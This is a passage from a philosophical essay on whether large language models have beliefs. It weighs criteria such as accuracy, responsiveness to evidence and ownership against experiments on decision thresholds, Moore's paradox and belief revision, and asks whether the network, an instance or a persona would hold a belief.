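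None of the four criteria requires a model to know or report its grounds. Herrmann and Levinstein considered replacing accuracy with reasonableness, so that a belief would have to fit the evidence in the model's training data and prompt. They decided against it mainly because truth is easier to check than which falsehoods a model trained on most of the internet could reasonably believe. Even reasonableness would require only that the evidence support the belief well enough, not that the model think about that evidence.

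Friedman and Duede raise a different problem, which is that an internal state marking a claim as "true" might be *acceptance*, roughly in Cohen's sense, and not belief. An engineer may believe that a bridge will hold but refuse to accept this when a school bus is about to cross. Acceptance varies with the stakes, while belief should respond only to evidence. Finding the state with a probe doesn't show which of the two it is, so we have to see what the model does when the stakes change.

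### Sixteen questions about one patient

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) changed the stakes many times. They gave nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, 500 cases in each of three areas. In the medical cases, a model read a patient's details and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second area, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them is secretly the werewolf. In the third, it predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

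For each case, the model responded to 16 prompts. Three asked how likely something was, such as the patient having the disease. The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient, and 12 of these presented the same choices in three ways. In one version, the model should order a test if the probability of disease is above a third. In another, missing a case is twice as bad as ordering a needless test. In the last, ordering a test is a bet that wins two points if the patient has the disease and loses one point if not. If the probability of disease is *z*, the bet wins an average of 2*z* − (1 − *z*) = 3*z* − 1 points, which is positive only if *z* is above a third. Someone who cares only about average results should therefore make the same decision in all three versions.

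Smolin and Wilder asked whether a single number for each case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, could account for all 16 responses. For decisions, their formula amounts to this:

$$\frac{P}{1-P}=\left(\frac{z/(1-z)}{t/(1-t)}\right)^{b}$$

Here *P* is the probability that the model outputs yes, and *z* is its degree of belief. The threshold *t* is the degree of belief at which the model is equally likely to output yes or no, and *b* is how sharply its decisions change around that threshold. If *t* is one third and *b* is 4, the model orders a test 94% of the time when its degree of belief is 50%, and 6% of the time when it is 20%. If *b* is 1 instead, the figures are 67% and 33%, so its degree of belief predicts its decisions much less well.

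The researchers fitted the formula to some of the cases and tested it on new ones. They inferred *z* from a model's probability judgments to predict its decisions, then inferred *z* from its decisions to predict its probability judgments. They measured how often the predictions put cases in the right order, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The score was between 0.8 and 0.95 for the most capable models and much lower for weaker ones. Using two hidden numbers per case instead of one did not noticeably improve the predictions. For the best models, the formula also worked well in areas and for kinds of instructions not used to fit it.

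The weaker models were more sensitive to wording, and often needed a higher degree of belief to say yes when the same choice was presented as a bet. In the strongest model such differences largely disappeared, and its threshold stayed close to the one the instructions implied. One number fitted a model's answers well even when we changed how bad a mistake would be, as we would expect of a belief. If the model had merely accepted that a patient was ill, we would expect its acceptance to vary with how bad a mistake would be. The main experiment covers only part of the test that Friedman and Duede want, because it did not give the models new evidence about the same patient.

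If having beliefs is just being predictable in the right way, as Dennett held, these results are strong but not conclusive evidence that the best models have them. A hospital could write a short program that calculates a patient's risk of kidney disease and applies whatever cutoff someone types in. A single number would predict its decisions almost perfectly, but Dennett would grant it only the poor kind of belief that a thermostat has. The language models have a stronger claim to belief because they can also judge werewolves and experiments, and can follow the same instruction in different words. How much stronger depends on how they behave outside such one-off decisions, which Smolin and Wilder leave to future work.

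They acknowledge that a skeptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything, as a defender of the ownership condition probably would. The results show that a model's statement about a patient is a good guide to its decisions, but not that the model sees the statement as its own view or understands that it could be wrong. The case is similar for the woman whose therapist convinces her that she believes her brother betrayed her. We can predict her behavior from that belief, but she doesn't recognize it as her view when she thinks about her brother. But this comparison also counts against the ownership condition, because we do say that she has the belief.

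### Arguments from a missing ability

Many arguments that language models have no beliefs rest on the claim that the models lack something belief requires. Cappelen and Dever, who think that ChatGPT has a full set of mental states, call this the *Game of Lacks* in *Going Whole Hog* (2025). One of their replies is that belief doesn't require the missing thing. They advise critics to check first whether their requirement would also imply that some people have no beliefs. This extends the parity argument from the ability to cite one's grounds to any ability.

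Another reply is that the capacity language models are said to lack is necessary, but that they have it. Proponents compare the dispute to a murder case. If Smith has signed a confession, and someone objects that the killer must have owned a gun, we should conclude that Smith owned a gun. Similarly, if answering questions requires understanding them, and we can see that a chatbot answers questions, we should conclude that it understands them.

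This reply works only if the evidence is as good as a confession. A critic will say that we see the chatbot produce text that would be an answer if a person had written it, and that whether it is an answer in the full sense is part of what is in dispute. Cappelen and Dever admit that the reply is somewhat weaker for beliefs, which we infer rather than observe.

Cappelen and Dever also consider the objection that a model has no justification for what it writes. When asked why it thinks the Velvet Underground influenced punk rock, ChatGPT mentions the band's abrasive sound, lyrics and do-it-yourself approach. Its ground for holding that Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia is harder to identify. The ground doesn't seem to be testimony from its training texts, because the model didn't understand English when it began training, and nobody can tell you something in a language you don't understand.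 Cappelen and Dever suggest that the model believes this because it is disposed to say it, and that the disposition is its evidence. They compare this to a native speaker sensing that a sentence is ungrammatical before she can say what is wrong with it.

The comparison is helpful because the speaker's impression is good evidence even though she can't explain it. But a model is disposed to write many things, including a speech by a man who thinks the Earth is flat if someone asks for one. If it believed whatever it was disposed to write, it would believe that the Earth is flat while writing that speech.

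Some people object that language models never *endorse* what they write. A person can write a speech for a play arguing that the Earth is flat without believing it, because she has views apart from the speech. To test whether a model does too, we could ask it to write the same speech and then plan a flight from Santiago to Sydney. If the route makes sense only on a round Earth, the model is planning with information separate from the speech, and it would be reasonable to look for its beliefs in that information. The ownership condition also requires the model to regard the information as its own view, and the flight plan doesn't show whether it does.

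### Commitments, sanctions and truth

A follower of Brandom could argue that language models have no beliefs because they don't undertake commitments. Within a single conversation, a chatbot can seem to undertake them. It may say that a mole is malignant, defend this when a doctor questions it, and withdraw it after reading the biopsy report, much as Ana did with the marsh tit. But if Ana tells Carol on Monday that the bird was a marsh tit, Carol can hold her to it on Tuesday. A new conversation with the chatbot usually starts without any record of the last, so the chatbot may have no earlier claim to defend or withdraw.

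This objection depends on how long a commitment has to last. Two strangers on a train can argue and concede points even if they never meet again. The chatbot can keep track of what it has said for the length of a conversation, which seems long enough for Brandom's game of giving and asking for reasons. A stronger objection is that the chatbot only imitates someone playing the game and has nothing at stake.

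Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn make an argument of this kind about assertion. They hold that a system can assert something only if others can sanction it for breaking the rules of assertion. A sanction must be bad for whoever receives it, but language models have no interests, so nothing can be bad for them. Cappelen and Dever reply that one could deny that assertion requires the possibility of sanction. The matter is hard to settle by example because almost every human speaker has something to lose.

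Even if Butlin and Viebahn are right, their argument is about assertion, not belief. Inferring that models can't believe from the claim that they can't assert would require Marcus's premise that every believer can assert what it believes, which he defends only for adults.

Emma Borg's objection, which Cappelen and Dever also quote, bears more directly on belief. She argues that models produce plausible falsehoods along with truths, and support both with invented evidence, because "the norm of LLM outputs is plausibility not truth." Belief requires taking something to be true, and a system governed only by that norm would not seem to do so.

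Cappelen and Dever reply that the people who wrote the training texts were mostly trying to say what is true. Training rewards a network for producing similar texts and so, they argue, gives it the aim of truth, much as natural selection gave the heart the function of pumping blood. But the texts also include novels, advertisements and lies, and training rewards the network for continuing those as well, so it must learn which text fits which context. Still, it could hardly continue a chemistry textbook well without keeping track of some chemistry. Borg may therefore be right about what training rewards, and the model may still distinguish true claims from false ones. Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use gives us a way to check whether it does and whether the distinction affects what it writes.

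Ordinary mistakes are weaker evidence against belief. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, discuss the argument that a model can't have an ability if it fails at easy versions of a task. They agree that a student who gets full marks from one teacher and does no better than chance with others probably hasn't learned arithmetic. But some failures have other explanations. Models have had trouble counting the letter *r* in "strawberry" because they receive the word in pieces such as "str", "aw" and "berry" instead of letter by letter, which is more like poor eyesight than poor counting. People also make strange mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many say two, though they know it was Noah.

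Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that we may attribute beliefs to language models until we find a good reason not to, if we understand belief in an undemanding way. They recommend more caution about attributing consciousness. A defender of the ownership condition would object that belief is demanding, so their conclusion does not settle the dispute about the five-step argument.

### Changing an answer and keeping it

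The responsiveness condition is easier to apply to a language model than the ownership condition. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss Helton's argument that anyone who has a belief must be able to revise it. Engineers usually stop changing a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, after training. This might suggest that the model can no longer revise anything.

The reply is that a model can learn from the text of a conversation without any change to its weights. Cappelen and Dever told ChatGPT about a bag of 1,000 marbles, of which 999 were large and red and one was small and blue. ChatGPT was 99.9% confident that a marble drawn at random would be red. When they added that the drawn marble was small, its confidence in red fell to zero. That revision is rational, but ChatGPT called the marble only "highly likely" to be blue, even though no other color was possible.

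If you tell a chatbot that a museum has closed, it may stop recommending the museum to you but recommend it to someone else an hour later, because it doesn't retain the correction in new conversations. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that people forget some of their beliefs too, but people don't usually return to exactly the view they held before they learned better. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that Helton's argument could allow models active beliefs, which arise as they process a prompt, while denying them stored ones. The chatbot's stored information about the museum would then keep guiding new conversations, although no conversation could correct it. This is odd, but if a man with severe amnesia had to learn every morning that the museum had closed, we would still say that he believed it for the rest of the day.

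It also matters why a model changes its answer. Suppose a model says that a mole is malignant and the user replies, "No, it isn't." If the user might be a dermatologist, the reply is some evidence, so the model should perhaps become a little less confident. A benign biopsy report should lower its confidence much more. A model that gave way equally to both would be following the user instead of the evidence, and one that gave way to neither would also be ignoring the evidence.

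Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to the view that models have beliefs, because a small change in the wording of a question can produce quite different behavior. They suggest two replies. The first is that perhaps the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and its varying answers are lies rather than changes of view. This could explain why a model agrees with whoever is asking, but it is less plausible when a harmless rewording changes the answer. The second is that each conversation involves a different agent with its own beliefs. Smolin and Wilder's results also reduce the problem for the most capable models, whose decisions depended much less on wording, at least in the three areas they tested.

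Herrmann and Levinstein are reluctant to require that a model's beliefs be stable over time. They note that philosophers agree more about how a person's beliefs should fit together at one moment than about how they should relate from day to day. But they think it may be reasonable to expect a model to keep some of its beliefs when it learns something new within a single conversation. This seems the least we should ask, since a model could hardly reason from a view that disappeared whenever the subject changed.

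### Moore's paradox on a worksheet

Marcus argued for the ownership condition from Moore's paradox, the oddity of saying "It's safe, but I don't believe that it is." If a language model treats such sentences as odd, it might seem to understand what it means to present a view as one's own. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this with Claude Haiku 5.5 and 11 models with public weights.

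Researchers tested language models on 200 simple claims, such as "The side gate is closed." For each claim, the models read three versions in which a woman called Robin sincerely said it and then added "but I don't believe that" (the Moorean version), "but that's okay" or "but it isn't". The models judged whether what she said made sense. Overall, they accepted "but that's okay" most often, the Moorean version less often and "but it isn't" least often, as people do. Rewording the Moorean version generally did not make it more acceptable to the models, so they weren't just recognizing a familiar string of words.

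Zheng and colleagues then changed the situation so that a teacher asks Robin to read aloud the sentence on her worksheet, "The side gate is closed," and add a comment of her own. Robin reads it and says, "but I don't believe that." This makes sense, because she isn't vouching for the sentence. Reading aloud raised the models' acceptance of the Moorean sentence by 53 percentage points when they reasoned before answering and by 40 when they didn't. It raised their acceptance of the harmless sentence by only 6 points with reasoning and 15 without. A further check had Robin say, "It's my turn, but I don't believe that," where "It's my turn" was not on the worksheet. Acceptance then changed by −4 points with reasoning and 10 without. So most of the models were sensitive to whether Robin was asserting the sentence or only reading it.

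The researchers also wanted to know whether the models worked this out by thinking about Robin. They described 12 situations that differed in what was true, what evidence she had, what she believed and what she was doing. In one, the gate is closed and looked closed to Robin, but a feeling makes her believe it is open. The models rated how likely she was to say each of four sentences in each situation. Separately, they read a sentence and rated how likely she was to be in each situation.

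If the models interpreted Robin by predicting what a speaker in her position would say, the two sets of ratings should match. In most models they didn't. For example, most of the Qwen models and all the Gemma models predicted that when Robin had the feeling about the gate, she would say it was not closed and would not use the Moorean sentence. But when given the Moorean sentence, they rated it possible that she was in that same situation. Such mismatches were more common when the models reasoned first. A few models, including the smallest Qwen model without reasoning, showed no mismatch.

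Part of this may be less irrational than it looks, because someone who hears a very odd remark looks for the least unlikely explanation, even if she would never have predicted the remark. But the models' written reasoning suggests that they took a shortcut. When the Moorean sentence came without any context, the models rejected it in about 70% of the reasoning texts by recalling Moore's paradox or the rule that people who sincerely assert something believe it. None of the texts contained reasoning from Robin's evidence and beliefs to what Robin could assert. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models seem to have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences. They add that written reasoning may not show how a model reached its judgment, and that larger commercial models might do better.

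Even a perfect score would have shown little about ownership, because every question was about Robin. A model can know that Robin's sentence is odd without treating any claim as its own. To test for ownership, we would have to look at how the model treats its own answers. Suppose it says that a mole is malignant, and later in the conversation writes that it does not believe this. If it regards the diagnosis as its view, it should treat the later sentence as retracting the diagnosis, and stop recommending surgery on that basis. If it still recommends surgery because of the diagnosis, its use of "I believe" has little to do with the claims it relies on.

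A poor score would not have shown that the models lack beliefs either. A three-year-old can believe that the gate is closed without knowing what is wrong with Robin's sentence.

### Who would hold the belief?

If a chatbot believes that a mole is malignant, it is not obvious what holds the belief. It could be the trained network, which takes part in thousands of conversations at once. It could be an *instance*, which is the network together with the text of one conversation. Or it could be the persona the network adopts, such as a helpful assistant or a character in a story.

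Smolin and Wilder compared the network with its instances. They had a Gemma model and a DeepSeek model think about each case five times without stating a probability, then continued each line of thought several times and asked for a probability. About half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case depended on which line of thought came before. For instance, if a model began by stressing one player's suspicious silence in a game of Werewolf, its later answers might all lean toward suspecting that player. Answers from one line of thought also helped predict decisions that followed another, but usually less well than answers from the same line did. Instances of one network therefore tended to share views, though each also formed some of its own.

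Once its training is over, the network is a poor candidate for belief on the responsiveness condition, because no conversation changes its weights. This applies even to "Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia", which the network seems well placed to believe because it would produce that sentence in almost any conversation. An instance can revise that belief if a user shows it good evidence that the capital has moved, and only an instance can believe that the marble in the bag is blue. An instance includes the network, so it can draw on everything the network has learned. It may exist for only a few minutes, but people also form beliefs that they lose within minutes, such as where they just put down a cup.

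The instance is therefore the best candidate if belief requires responsiveness, but assigning beliefs to the instance doesn't solve the problem of the flat-Earth speech. One conversation can include the speech, an astronomer's reply, and the chatbot's own advice on which to believe. If all three expressed the beliefs of a single instance, that instance would contradict itself. Assigning the beliefs to personas avoids this, because the flat-Earther and the astronomer are different characters. The ownership condition can then apply to each character, since each can speak of "my view" and defend it.

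Speaking of "my view" is not enough to make a character a believer. Hamlet speaks of his suspicions too, and we can predict much of what he does from them, though nobody in the theater actually has them. The assistant persona differs importantly from Hamlet, whose lines are fixed, because it can change its advice in response to a patient's biopsy report.
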